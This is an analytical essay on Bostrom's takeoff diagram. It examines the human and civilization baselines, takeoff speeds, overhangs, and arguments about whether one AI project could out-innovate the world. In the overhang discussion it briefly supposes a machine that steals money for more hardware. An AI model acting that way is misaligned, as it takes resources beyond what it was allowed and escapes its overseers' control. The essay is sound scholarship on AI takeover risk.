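# The human baseline and the civilization baseline in Bostrom's account of AI takeoff

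## Bostrom's diagram of a takeoff

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is about what may happen if people build machines that far exceed them in general intelligence. Bostrom is a philosopher who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford. In the preface he says he is not claiming that a breakthrough is near or that anyone can predict its date precisely, and most of the book concerns what would follow one. The book found readers well outside philosophy. Brundage (2015), in *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, mentions enthusiastic recommendations from Bill Gates and Elon Musk, along with a run of opinion pieces that tried to debunk worries about such machines by pointing to the limits of AI at the time. Brundage objects that these pieces missed the argument, which is that making such machines safe looks hard enough to justify starting decades ahead.

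In Chapter 4 of the book, Bostrom considers how long it would take, once a machine matches people in general reasoning ability, for some machine to become radically superintelligent. He calls a very rapid transition an intelligence explosion, and he insists that its speed is a separate matter from its date. Someone could think human-level machines are a century away, or have no opinion on the date, and still firmly believe that the transition from there to superintelligence would be quick.

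To keep the two matters apart he draws a diagram, Figure 7, on page 63 of the 2014 hardcover.

### The curve and its marks

Bostrom's diagram plots the intellectual capability of the most advanced machine in existence against time. The capability axis has no units. A single curve rises from "now", meaning 2014, when Bostrom judged the best AI system to be far below an ordinary person on any reasonable measure of general ability. Horizontal lines mark different levels of capability, and the important feature is when the curve reaches each one.

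The lowest line is the human baseline. Bostrom defines it as the effective intellectual capability of a representative adult who has the information sources and technological aids available in developed countries. The machine is therefore compared with a person who has a library, a computer and a search engine, rather than an unaided one. The takeoff begins when the curve reaches this line.

The civilization baseline is higher up, where the machine's capability equals the combined intellectual capability of all humanity. The takeoff ends higher still, at strong superintelligence, which Bostrom describes as a level vastly above the combined intellect of present humanity. The machine may go on improving after that. Bostrom gives no separate estimate of how long the machine would take to get from the human baseline to the civilization baseline.

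Bostrom does not put a number on "vastly" in his definition of strong superintelligence. By contrast, when he defines a fast mind in chapter 3, he explains "much faster" as several orders of magnitude. The end of the takeoff is therefore much less definite than a line on a chart makes it look.

The remaining mark is the crossover, the point after which the system's improvement comes mainly from its own actions rather than from work that others do on it. *Superintelligence 6* (Grace, 2014), a chapter summary for an online reading group, places the crossover between the two baselines, though Bostrom says only that a system may pass it at some time during the takeoff.

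Bostrom fixes both baselines at their 2014 level by stipulation, while expressly allowing that individual people may become more capable before the machine arrives. A machine that reached the human baseline in 2040 would have matched an adult of 2014 with the tools of 2014, and it might still lag behind the people around it. Some readers have disputed the choice, but it makes the length of a takeoff depend only on how long the curve takes to rise from one set height to another, and not also on how fast people are improving.

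The diagram is not a guide to how steeply the curve should rise. Grace takes the curve's shape to be an example and probably not a prediction. This seems right, because Bostrom introduces the diagram as a schematic that sets some complications aside. He makes his case about the slope only later in the chapter, where he treats the rate of improvement as design effort divided by the difficulty of improving the system.

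### Ways of being superintelligent

The single vertical axis also has to represent three kinds of superiority that Bostrom distinguishes in chapter 3. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster; at ten thousand times the speed of a brain, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose joint performance, across many very general fields, vastly exceeds that of any present cognitive system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, by at least as much as people are smarter than chimpanzees or elephants.

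*Superintelligence 5*, a post from the same reading group, illustrates this with a baker, who can be better by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. The post also questions whether the collective kind is a distinct way of being intelligent, since adding minds looks more like a means of getting work done faster or better. Bostrom does not think the form matters much in the long run, because any of the three could eventually develop the technology to create the others.

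Bostrom defines superintelligence generally, on page 52, as greatly outperforming the best current human minds across many very general fields. Strong superintelligence is measured against everyone combined. A machine could therefore count as superintelligent while still well short of the civilization baseline. Bostrom describes an imagined machine that knows much more than any human being and thinks vastly faster as at least "weakly superintelligent", a lower grade that has no line in Figure 7.

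### Slow, moderate and fast

Bostrom sorts takeoffs into three classes by duration. He is interested in how much people could still do during a takeoff, and he does not derive the boundaries between the classes from a theory of machine intelligence.

A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, which leaves time for politics to work. People can try one approach, see it fail and try another. Universities can train experts in a subject that did not exist when the takeoff began, and groups that are losing out can organize. States that fear an arms race can negotiate treaties and work out how to enforce them. If the world needed new secure infrastructure, or even mass surveillance of AI researchers, people would have time to build it. Bostrom adds that most preparations made before the takeoff would become obsolete as better solutions emerged.

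In a moderate takeoff, which lasts months or years, people can respond but have little time to analyse the situation or solve hard coordination problems. They could not develop and deploy new systems, so they would have to use the ones they already had. Bostrom expects turbulence. In his example, cheap digital minds, some of them perhaps emulations (software copies of human brains), enter the labour market in large numbers over a few years. Laid-off workers protest, and governments come under pressure to guarantee a living wage or to tax employers who use the new labour. He thinks any relief won this way would be short-lived unless its supporters could somehow build it into permanent power structures. He also suspects that small groups could gain outsized influence during such rapid change.

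A fast takeoff is over in minutes, hours or days. Bostrom writes, "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost." In the slower of these takeoffs, someone might still manage an act like opening the nuclear suitcase, but only if it was simple or had been planned and programmed in advance. Everything else would depend on preparations already in place.

The classes also differ in how secret a takeoff could be. News of a slow takeoff would certainly get out. News of a moderate one might stay within a small circle, such as a covert military programme, and a government that was watching private projects could nationalize one or shut it down. In a fast takeoff, news would hardly have time to spread, so outsiders could intervene only before the onset, on a guess that some project was close to takeoff.

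These classes are rough. On page 64 none of them covers weeks, while in chapter 5 Bostrom counts weeks as fast and "many years" as slow. The imprecision matters little in chapter 5, where he uses the classes to ask whether rival projects would take off together. He looks at six technologies over which the great powers raced in the twentieth century, including the fission bomb, the satellite and the intercontinental missile. The gap between the leader and the next to succeed ranged from about one month to about sixty. Gaps of that size are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. A takeoff lasting days would almost certainly involve only the leading project, one lasting decades would involve several in parallel, and one of intermediate length could involve one or several.

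### Three questions in one picture

In the caption to Figure 7, Bostrom warns against conflating three questions: whether and when a takeoff will happen, how steep it will be, and how large a fraction of the world economy will take part in it.

In the diagram, the length of the flat run before the curve reaches the human baseline represents the date when human-level AI arrives. In chapter 1, Bostrom reviewed surveys of experts and thought it reasonable to give human-level machines a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century, with some chance of their coming much sooner or much later. He has since sounded more impressed. *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning* (Al-Sibai, 2025) quotes him as saying that the world appears to be "on the track towards" artificial general intelligence. This remark concerns the date and not the slope, since a takeoff can be slow or be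 over in a week whether it starts early or late.

The three classes differ in how steep the takeoff is, meaning how quickly the curve rises from the human baseline to strong superintelligence.

The curve in the diagram follows only the most advanced system and, as Bostrom points out, does not show the share of the economy. It would look the same whether one laboratory's machine improved rapidly while everyone else carried on as before, or thousands of firms improved their machines together and the leader was only slightly ahead. For anyone worried about a single project gaining control, this difference may matter more than the curve's slope. Bostrom has more recently allowed for something like the second case, writing in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that superintelligence may arrive through a continuous and distributed process, with no specific moment of launch.

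### A conclusion without precedent

Bostrom concedes that many readers will find a slow takeoff the most likely kind and a fast one absurd. The closest historical parallels are the Agricultural Revolution, which took centuries to millennia, and the Industrial Revolution, which took decades to centuries. Nothing of that magnitude has ever happened within a few years. The base rate for a fast or moderate takeoff is therefore zero, and Bostrom writes that "it lacks precedent outside myth and religion". An endnote gives the partial exception of nuclear war, which people have widely recognized for half a century could end the existing world order in minutes or hours. That is a precedent for taking sudden endings seriously, but hardly for a sudden rise in ability.

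In chapter 1, Bostrom quotes estimates by the economist Robin Hanson that the world economy doubled every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to about two weeks. Bostrom does not base his case on fitting curves to past growth, and says that there are stronger reasons.

Those reasons concern how hard a human-level machine would be to improve and how much effort would go into improving it, and because of them he sets the historical record aside. On page 65 he says that a slow takeoff is improbable and that a takeoff, if one happens, will likely be explosive. His wording is milder on page 77, where he says that a fast or moderate takeoff "looks more likely" but that he cannot exclude a slow one, partly because nobody yet knows how hard it would be to improve the software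 of a human-level machine.

Even the milder version covers a wide range of speeds. A five-year takeoff counts as moderate, so it would support the conclusion as well as a five-minute one, though few people would call it explosive and the two would leave humanity in very different positions. Grace calls the argument for a relatively fast takeoff one of the most controversial in the book, reconstructs it in ten steps that end with a transition "within minutes to years", and does not think it holds. Brundage finds the analogies and arguments provocative but says they hardly settle the issue.

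In an endnote, Bostrom also considers that there might be no takeoff. He has argued that superintelligence is technically feasible, so he thinks that if it never arrives, something has probably prevented it, such as an existential catastrophe.

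## The human baseline: matching one person

A machine reaches the human baseline, Bostrom's lower line, when it matches an ordinary adult with ordinary tools. It does not have to match a chemist at chemistry or a lawyer at law. The tools raise the standard a good deal. An adult with a search engine can find the boiling point of mercury or a model tenancy agreement, so a machine that matched only what the same adult remembers would fall below the baseline.

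AI developers use "human baseline" differently, to mean the score that a group of people got on a particular test. ARC-AGI-3, for example, puts a player into unfamiliar interactive environments without written instructions, and the player has to work out the goal. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human baseline on 96% of the levels. This baseline is measured, unlike Bostrom's line, but it covers only one kind of puzzle. Even if a machine beat people on dozens of such tests, someone would still have to decide how much each test counts to judge whether the machine had reached the level in his diagram.

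### Adding up uneven abilities

Bostrom's example of a machine at this level has uneven abilities. On page 71 he imagines a program that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old, but at roughly the speed of TextRunner, a University of Washington system that worked with 500 million web pages. The program thinks much faster than an adult and has a much better memory, but it knows much less. Overall, he says, it may be roughly equal to a human in general problem-solving.

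That "perhaps" matters because whether the program matches the adult can depend on how its abilities are weighted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the program has 100 times an adult's speed, a tenth of the adult's knowledge and half the understanding. If we weight all three equally, by multiplying them and taking the cube root, the program scores 1.7 against the adult's 1. If we instead give speed a fifth of the weight and knowledge and understanding two fifths each, the same program scores 0.76.

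In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue against ranking minds in general on a single scale, and they quote Bostrom's description of his two baselines as an example of the practice. The two philosophers treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and as more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. Because nobody has a neutral list of goals and environments, a tester could sort tasks into types, weight the types and compute a score of 3.56 under Model X, then get a very different score under an equally plausible Model Y.

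Chilson and Schwitzgebel do not think using people as the standard helps, because humans are good at what their evolution and brains prepared them for and poor at much else, such as arithmetic or holding many items in mind. They do not think IQ helps either, because a language model could score above average without having the wider abilities that may go along with IQ in people. They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence" that is far better than people at some things and worse at others, and that never passes through a stage of being humanlike overall.

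A defender of the diagram could answer that a machine can equal a person in overall intelligence without resembling one, just as climbers on different paths up a mountain all pass the three-quarter mark. Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider this comparison and reply that intelligence has no well-defined summit or three-quarter mark.

A better reply is that Bostrom doesn't need a precise scale. He wrote that the best AI of 2014 was far below the human baseline on "any reasonable metric", meaning that every sensible weighting would put it there. A machine that did at least as well as an ordinary adult at every intellectual task would be at or above the baseline under any weighting. Sensible weightings disagree only about systems between these two cases. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also make loose comparisons like this when they call chess programs narrower than people by almost any plausible metric.

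On this reply, the human baseline is a band rather than a line. The vagueness is harmless if a machine crosses the band in a month. But if the crossing takes twenty years, one observer could time the takeoff from the bottom of the band and call it slow, while another could time it from the top and call it fast. The top may also be very high. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think people will probably keep some advantages for as long as machines are built differently from brains, so a machine might not match a person on every sensible weighting of abilities until it was already far ahead in nearly everything else.

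### The machines of late 2026

The best systems of late 2026 are hard to place against the human baseline. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and its model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checkers (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, 2026). Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026). Because Claude worked with an expert, the proof does not show what it can do alone. Still, an ordinary adult with a library and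 a search engine could not have made that suggestion.

On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. The higher score seems the fairer comparison with Bostrom's adult, who also has technological aids, because preserving the model's reasoning is about as generous as allowing a person a notepad. But AGI Society notes that ARC Prize, which runs the test, warns against taking a near-perfect score as proof of general intelligence.

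Performance on ordinary computer work would be more relevant than performance on puzzles. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Without an ordinary adult's scores on the same tasks, these figures do not show whether Astra does better or worse than that adult.

Bostrom's curve follows a single system, the most advanced in existence, which outsiders may not be able to examine. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model stronger than Astra produced the proof, and Astra then formalized and verified it. AGI Society points out that when abilities are spread over several systems, no single system has them all.

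The systems of late 2026 would rank well above an ordinary adult of 2014 on a weighting that favours knowledge, calculation and written argument, but might not on one that favours handling everyday business reliably. They are probably inside the band, nearer its top than its bottom.

### Claims that the level has been reached

Early in 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that current language models already have general intelligence. In a University of California article, Erika Johnson quotes Chen's conclusion that if individual humans have general intelligence, current models do too. On the four writers' account, general intelligence requires breadth (ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance within those domains). It does not require perfection, humanlike mechanisms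 or a body. On the last point they cite Stephen Hawking, whose physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence.

They sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation, the second is olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They judged that models had reached the first two. Few people get past the first, so the academic parts of this standard are stricter than Bostrom's baseline of a representative adult.

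Several philosophers objected in the comments under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a report on the article. Tim Maudlin argued that a large enough look-up table could produce all the right answers without being intelligent, so it matters how a system arrives at its output. That may be a good objection to calling the models intelligent, but it does not apply to the human baseline. The baseline concerns effective capability, and a table that could answer everything would be highly capable in that sense.

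Daniel Story complained that the four begin with a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, but later dismiss tasks involving movement as an anthropocentric requirement. The blog reply *Turing cycles* (2026) finds another slip, from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" (AGI).

The term "AGI" is a poor guide to Bostrom's human baseline. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, observes that the meaning of this once technical term has shifted. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he personally thought "we're there". Neither gave a definition. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded to Huang by citing criteria he had set out with Miles Brundage, which require a system to complete at least eight of ten very different tasks.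 An ordinary adult could fall well short of that standard.

The year before, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written in *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025) that "the takeoff has started". He argued that researchers could already use AI to do AI research faster. He called this a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", while granting that it was not a system rewriting its own code unaided. Fortune (2025) likewise took the "event horizon" in his essay to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself. Bostrom's takeoff starts when machines match an ordinary adult, whereas Altman's could start while they still fell well short in most respects. Altman also called ChatGPT in some sense more powerful than any human who has ever lived, but he based this on its reach, since hundreds of millions of people rely on it.

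Others, who also used their own definition, denied in 2025 that a takeoff had begun. They followed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano in measuring takeoff by how quickly the world economy doubles, and they could see no effect of AI on world output. Both they and Altman could have been right, because he was describing laboratories rather than the economy.

### From the village idiot to Einstein

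Bostrom gives two reasons to think that progress might speed up around the human level. He illustrates one of them in Figure 8, on page 70, with an idea from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. A line runs from a mouse through a chimpanzee to a "village idiot" and Einstein, with the last two almost touching. Yudkowsky argues that people treat a dull person and a brilliant one as the two ends of the scale, although they are close together in the range of all possible minds. AI might therefore spend years moving past the mouse and the chimpanzee, looking stupid throughout, and then go from below the dullest person to above the brightest in about a month. In the caption, Bostrom claims only that building an AI at the village idiot's level will almost certainly take longer than improving it until it is much smarter than any human.

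Game-playing programs took decades to cross much of the human range in chess, Go and checkers. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* reports that chess programs took about forty years to climb from a rating of 1300 to 2800, on a scale where a beginner has about 800 and a world champion about 2800. Go programs took about 25 years to cover most of the human range. In checkers, a program could challenge a respectable amateur in 1952, and another beat the second-highest-rated player in history in 1994. Progress was faster on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, where programs went from the lower end of champion level to beating the best in two or three years, though AI Impacts guesses that crossing the whole human range would have taken at least a decade.

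Most of these examples are board games, as the page concedes, and general intelligence might behave differently, especially if machines were improving themselves. The page also answers the objection that human brains are too alike to differ widely in ability. Harmful mutations constantly break small parts of brains, and a machine with a broken part closely resembles a working one but performs much worse. The resemblance does not show that the working machine was easy to build or would be easy to improve.

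Scott Alexander had once found the Figure 8 argument convincing, partly because of Go. In September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in an even game, and in March 2016 one beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1. He reconsiders in Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, because the longer record shows decades of gradual improvement before that jump. He wonders whether machines that are superhuman at some sub-skills and subhuman at others average out in the human range, but finds it surprising that the average should land there so often. He ends with the explanation that the human range is enormous, because people are so far beyond other animals. Machines would then cross it slowly. It would also mean that evolution scaled intelligence up very quickly, so machine intelligence might be easy to scale once somebody had the right design.

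Language models provided a new test of the argument. In 2025 Yudkowsky conceded that he had underestimated the distance between the village idiot and Einstein. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who had once worked at Yudkowsky's institute, called the claim the most obvious example of Yudkowsky and his circle being very wrong about how AI would go, and said they had never publicly reckoned with it. A reader objected that the original essay was about how much room there is above human intelligence, and that the last eight years had no bearing on that question. Shlegeris agreed and said he had been sloppy. Yudkowsky then told Shlegeris he had nothing to take back. Yudkowsky said he had indeed been wrong about how long a machine would need to get from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein, and had not been talking about the room above human intelligence.

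Yudkowsky also pointed out that the stretch lasted about five years, less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, and that models had arguably reached the village-idiot level only with GPT-4o or o1, both from 2024. Mathematics may have gone faster still. One participant in the discussion said that the best language model barely reasoned until December 2024. Within eight months two systems had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November 2026. That progress took two years, far less than the forty that chess took but much longer than a month. Bostrom's caption has proved more accurate than the passage from Yudkowsky that he quotes beside it.

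### Resources waiting at the human level

The second reason for a speed-up is what Bostrom calls an overhang, meaning existing resources that a machine could quickly exploit once it was able to. In his example of the fast ten-year-old reader, the machine reads and masters the whole Library of Congress within a few weeks of reaching rough parity. It is then at least weakly superintelligent, although nobody has improved its algorithms.

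Computers could provide a similar boost. If the first human-level program ran on a PC, a million dollars would buy enough machines to scale it up by a factor of thousands, though expansion would cost far more if the program already needed a supercomputer. Bostrom thinks buying hardware might easily add several orders of magnitude of computing power, and custom chips might add one or two more. He considers an overhang of algorithms, in which improvements have been designed in advance, possible but less likely.

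In the discussion of *Superintelligence 6*, Katja Grace objects that developers would not leave such resources unused. A machine that reads at enormous speed would presumably have read most of the internet while it was still learning to read. If extra hardware is cheap and useful, the developers would already have bought it. These gains would therefore already have helped the machine reach the level of one person.

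One commenter in the same discussion replied that the ability to use the resources might arrive suddenly, if machines below the human level could not really read at all. The commenter recognised that the sudden jump would then need an explanation, which the overhang cannot provide. Another suggestion was that a human-level machine could earn or steal the money for more hardware. This might transform a project run by a few people in a basement, but a government programme would have had the money from the start.

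Bostrom expected a large boost from existing text on the condition that the machine reaches human level without having had access to it, or without having been able to digest it. Grace was right on this point, since language models don't meet the first half of that condition. Developers trained them on internet text from the beginning. They are almost the opposite of the ten-year-old reader: they had more knowledge than any person long before they could reason as well as an ordinary adult.

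Training on human text may have helped AI reach the human level quickly but left it to progress more slowly after that. In the 2025 discussion of Yudkowsky's concession, one participant argued that models quickly reached a roughly human standard because developers could scrape vast amounts of human writing from the internet, and that progress then slowed because nobody can scrape a comparable supply from much smarter minds. Another replied that measured progress showed no such slowdown. AI results in mathematics the following year favour the second view, at least in a field where a computer can check the answers.

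The second half of Bostrom's condition leaves more room for a jump. A model can have a textbook in its training data and still make poor use of it, so better reasoning might let it get more out of text it was trained on long ago. Grace's objection is weaker against hardware, because building a system usually takes far more computing power than running it. Readers of Slate Star Codex noted that one version of the Go program AlphaGo used about 1,200 processors and 170 graphics chips, while the later version that beat the champion Ke Jie ran on a single machine. A company that needed a vast data centre to train its first human-level system could therefore run many copies of it straight away. The jump would be smaller if the company was already running as many copies of a slightly weaker predecessor.

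## The civilization baseline: matching all of humanity

Bostrom's civilization baseline represents the combined intellectual capability of everyone alive in 2014, but he gives no rule for combining individual capabilities. A company that could run many copies of a human-level machine therefore couldn't tell from his account how many copies would match humanity. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of his argument, objects that he doesn't provide any units for intelligence. A tester can check the human baseline by comparing a machine with an adult working at a computer, but nobody can test all of humanity that way.

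### What a group can do

How much a group can do depends on the task as well as the group's size. If a million people each transcribe a page, they transcribe a million pages. If they all try to prove the same theorem, the group succeeds as soon as one of them finds a proof, and most of the others' work is wasted. A hospital can do things that no number of surgeons could do alone, because it also has nurses, pharmacists and maintenance staff.

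Garry Kasparov once played and won a chess game against thousands of people, who coordinated in an online forum led by four chess masters. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), Yudkowsky takes the game as evidence that human brains combine poorly, since one slightly better player beat a group with thousands of times as much brain matter. He suspects that speech is too slow to join brains together effectively. If he is right, the civilization baseline is much lower than the number of people suggests.

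But chess is close to the worst case for a crowd, because players cannot divide a game among themselves. The same thousands would easily have beaten Kasparov at mapping a coastline. According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom's collective superintelligence likewise does best at tasks that split into parallel parts, and it improves by gaining members or organizing them better.

If better organization raises capability, the 2014 population alone does not determine the civilization baseline. The baseline could be what people actually achieved that year, despite duplicated work and quarrels, or the far higher level they could have achieved by cooperating. Bostrom defines the human baseline as an "effective" capability, which suggests that he means what people actually achieved.

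In the discussion of *Superintelligence 6*, someone proposed measuring productivity instead, weighted by the economic usefulness of the products. This would allow a surgeon's work to be compared with a farmer's in terms of money. Another participant objected that markets also pay lavishly for professional sport, and that the economy of the next century may look nothing like this one. Prices also fall as supply grows, so if a machine made legal advice almost free, the same advice would count for much less.

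### How much belongs to civilization

The AI researcher François Chollet thinks that people owe most of their ability to civilization. In a 2017 essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion, which Yudkowsky quotes at length, he wrote that "our brains are modules in a cognitive system much larger than ourselves". The rest of the system includes books, computers, mathematics and other people. Chollet cites feral children, who by his account can no longer acquire language after growing up outside human culture. He adds that people with extremely high IQs don't solve the great open problems and take over the world, as he would expect them to if brains mattered most.

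Chollet argues that no individual can build an AI more intelligent than a person, because that takes billions of people accumulating knowledge over thousands of years. An AI with a superhuman brain likewise could not, on its own, build an AI more intelligent than itself. It would add its work to civilization's, and AI would keep improving at the roughly linear pace that Chollet sees in science. In Bostrom's terms, Chollet puts the human and civilization baselines very far apart and doubts that any single system could get from the first to the second.

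Yudkowsky replies that chimpanzees also depend on their surroundings, and this did not stop humans from becoming far more capable than chimpanzees. Einstein and von Neumann had brains of ordinary size and speed, so we can learn little from their careers about a mind a hundred times larger or a million times faster. His main example is the board game Go. Human skill at Go is as much a product of civilization as anything, since players learn from masters and a vast store of recorded games. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero started from scratch, played against itself for three days and far surpassed the best humans.

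A machine has passed the civilization baseline in Go. But Go is unusually convenient, because a program can play itself any number of times and the rules always determine who won. Someone learning to run a hospital can't practice this way. Yudkowsky sees no sharp divide between Go and general reasoning, but he offers no example of a machine that learned general reasoning from scratch.

A better answer to Chollet is that a machine doesn't have to start from nothing. Books and computer code are the easiest parts of civilization to copy, and developers have already trained language models on a great deal of both. Laboratories, courts and supply chains are harder to copy, and so are the habits of people who have worked together for years.

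It is unclear whether the civilization baseline includes humanity's tools. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, separate intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems by using things like technological artifacts. A machine could out-think every scientist of 2014 and still be unable to do what they did with their equipment. Bostrom's word "intellectual" suggests that the civilization baseline covers only thinking, yet his human baseline explicitly includes a person's tools.

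### A million copies

An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Suppose a company runs one million copies of a machine that is as capable as one ordinary adult. Each copy works ten times as fast as a human and for three times as many hours, because it never sleeps. Together, the copies do the work of 1,000,000 × 10 × 3 = 30 million workers.

About 7.3 billion people were alive in 2014, so the million copies are equivalent to about 0.4% of humanity. The company would need some 243 million copies to match everyone by this count. But the world had only about 7.8 million researchers in 2013, according to UNESCO figures in CONAHEC's *Report Shows Global Disparities in Where Researchers Work*, and the million copies are equivalent to nearly four times that many people.

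The 0.4% figure probably understates what the copies could do, because the population includes infants and the retired, and most working adults do not spend their days on intellectual problems. The comparison with researchers overstates it, because the copies are equal to ordinary adults, and thirty million people picked at random could not replace the world's scientists. Identical copies would also have the same gaps in their knowledge, whereas the 7.8 million researchers have studied different things.

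Speed may also help less than the multiplication implies. Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers' brains ran 1,000 times faster, AI might progress only 50 times faster, because they would still have to wait for their computers. If a tenfold speed-up followed the same curve, it would make progress only about 3.7 times faster. The 30 million would then shrink to 11 million, only 1.4 times the number of researchers.

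### Counting research effort

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, compares AI with human researchers rather than with all of humanity. It measures "AI research effort" by the number of human researchers, working remotely, needed to match the contribution of all the AI systems running at the time.

On the paper's figures, human research effort grows by about 4% a year and AI research effort grows at least 25-fold. The 25 is the product of a roughly tenfold annual fall in the cost of running a model of a given ability and a roughly 2.5-fold annual growth in the computing power available for running models. Growing 25-fold is an increase of 2,400%, which is 600 times 4%. The paper's tables use this figure of 600, while its text also gives "more than 500x".

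The estimate assumes that developers use all their gains to run more copies and none to make the copies smarter. The paper reasonably argues that this makes the estimate too low. The estimate also assumes that the trends continue until AI effort equals human effort, which the paper describes as likely within two decades. The paper then gives two scenarios for the following ten years. In the conservative one, a shortage of power has stopped training runs from growing, AI does not accelerate its own software, and the other trends slow by about 30%. AI effort still grows fivefold a year. In the aggressive one, AI effort matches human effort soon, AI speeds up work on its own software, and AI effort continues to grow 25-fold a year.

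The paper's scenario starts with 100,000 AI researchers at the level of human experts. Their number or ability keeps doubling until they surpass the world's roughly ten million human researchers and later all eight billion people. If AI effort grew 25-fold each year, they would pass the second baseline about two years after the first. The gap would be about four years at fivefold growth and nearly ten if AI effort doubled each year. The faster AI effort grows, the less it matters whether the baseline is human researchers or all of humanity.

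However, equal effort does not guarantee equal results, because researchers duplicate each other's work and tend to make the easy discoveries first. In the paper's model, research effort must grow about 600-fold over a decade to produce a century's worth of progress in that time.

Measuring in researcher-equivalents can also make a narrow machine seem more capable than it is. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is nowhere near the civilization baseline, because it does only one thing. But it has predicted more than 200 million structures, which is in some ways equivalent to millions of researcher-years of experiments. The 7.8 million researchers in UNESCO's count would need about seven weeks to do each million researcher-years of work.

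Forethought's measure is useful for judging how fast technology might advance, but it leaves out most of humanity's other intellectual work, such as running farms, deciding lawsuits and winning elections. A machine could therefore match humanity in research while remaining below Bostrom's civilization baseline.

### A line that stays in 2014

Several readers thought that the line should not be flat. In the reading group's discussion of chapter 4, one participant wanted to redraw both baselines with an upward slope because information sources and tools improve, and argued that people with good AI tools could reach strong superintelligence by 2014 standards. Another noted that if humanity keeps improving, its contribution to improving the machine grows too. The crossover then moves up the curve while strong superintelligence stays where it is, so a machine could become strongly superintelligent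 while others were still doing most of the work of improving it.

The baselines in Bostrom's diagram are flat because he fixes them at 2014 levels of capability. Robin Hanson inferred from the flat lines that the project in the diagram shares none of its innovations and that the tools available to everyone else barely improve in the meantime, but neither follows from Bostrom's definition. Because the civilization baseline is fixed, a machine can also pass it without being more capable than humanity is at that time.

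The difference might be small. If human research effort has grown by 4% a year since 2014, it was about 1.6 times as large in 2026. AI effort growing 25-fold a year would make up that difference in about eight weeks.

It could also be very large, because humanity at the time would have machines of its own. Grace points out in the same discussion that the world outside any one AI project includes rival projects, which might be growing just as fast. If these rivals improved every part of the economy that depends on labour, growth outside the leading project should speed up too. Humanity's capability could then rise nearly as fast as the best machine's, and that machine might never get far ahead of everyone else combined.

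### One project against the world

Hanson finds it plausible that machines will eventually do almost every mental task better than people. His main objection is that a single project with a tiny share of the world's resources probably could not out-innovate everyone else, who are also innovating as well as they can. He thinks "intelligence" is a name for being good at many mental tasks, which takes thousands of well-made parts, and that there is no one place to improve them all. He compares such a project to a blacksmith in the year 1000 who forges "industry" in his workshop and then brandishes it in the town square.

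He had already put a version of this to Yudkowsky in 2008, in an exchange of blog posts later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool that makes tools for improving its own tools and keeps the main improvements secret until it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. He then asked what would persuade an investor that this could work.

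The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would rapidly improve one another, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team was years ahead of almost everyone, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation is that tools need "thousands of small insights" rather than just a few key ones, and these usually come from a large community of builders and users.

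Yudkowsky agreed with Hanson that leaked information and shared standards keep competitors close together. He added a factor he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought recursivity and the tendency of early wins to make later ones easier together explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. Hanson was not sure he understood recursivity, and did not see why AIs should have more of a cumulative advantage than human tool teams.

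Engelbart's case doesn't settle the matter, because his tools improved while the people using them kept the same brains. A machine that improved itself would also become a better toolmaker. A project with a million fast copies might supply its own large community of builders and users, though Hanson could still ask how it got so many copies before its rivals did.

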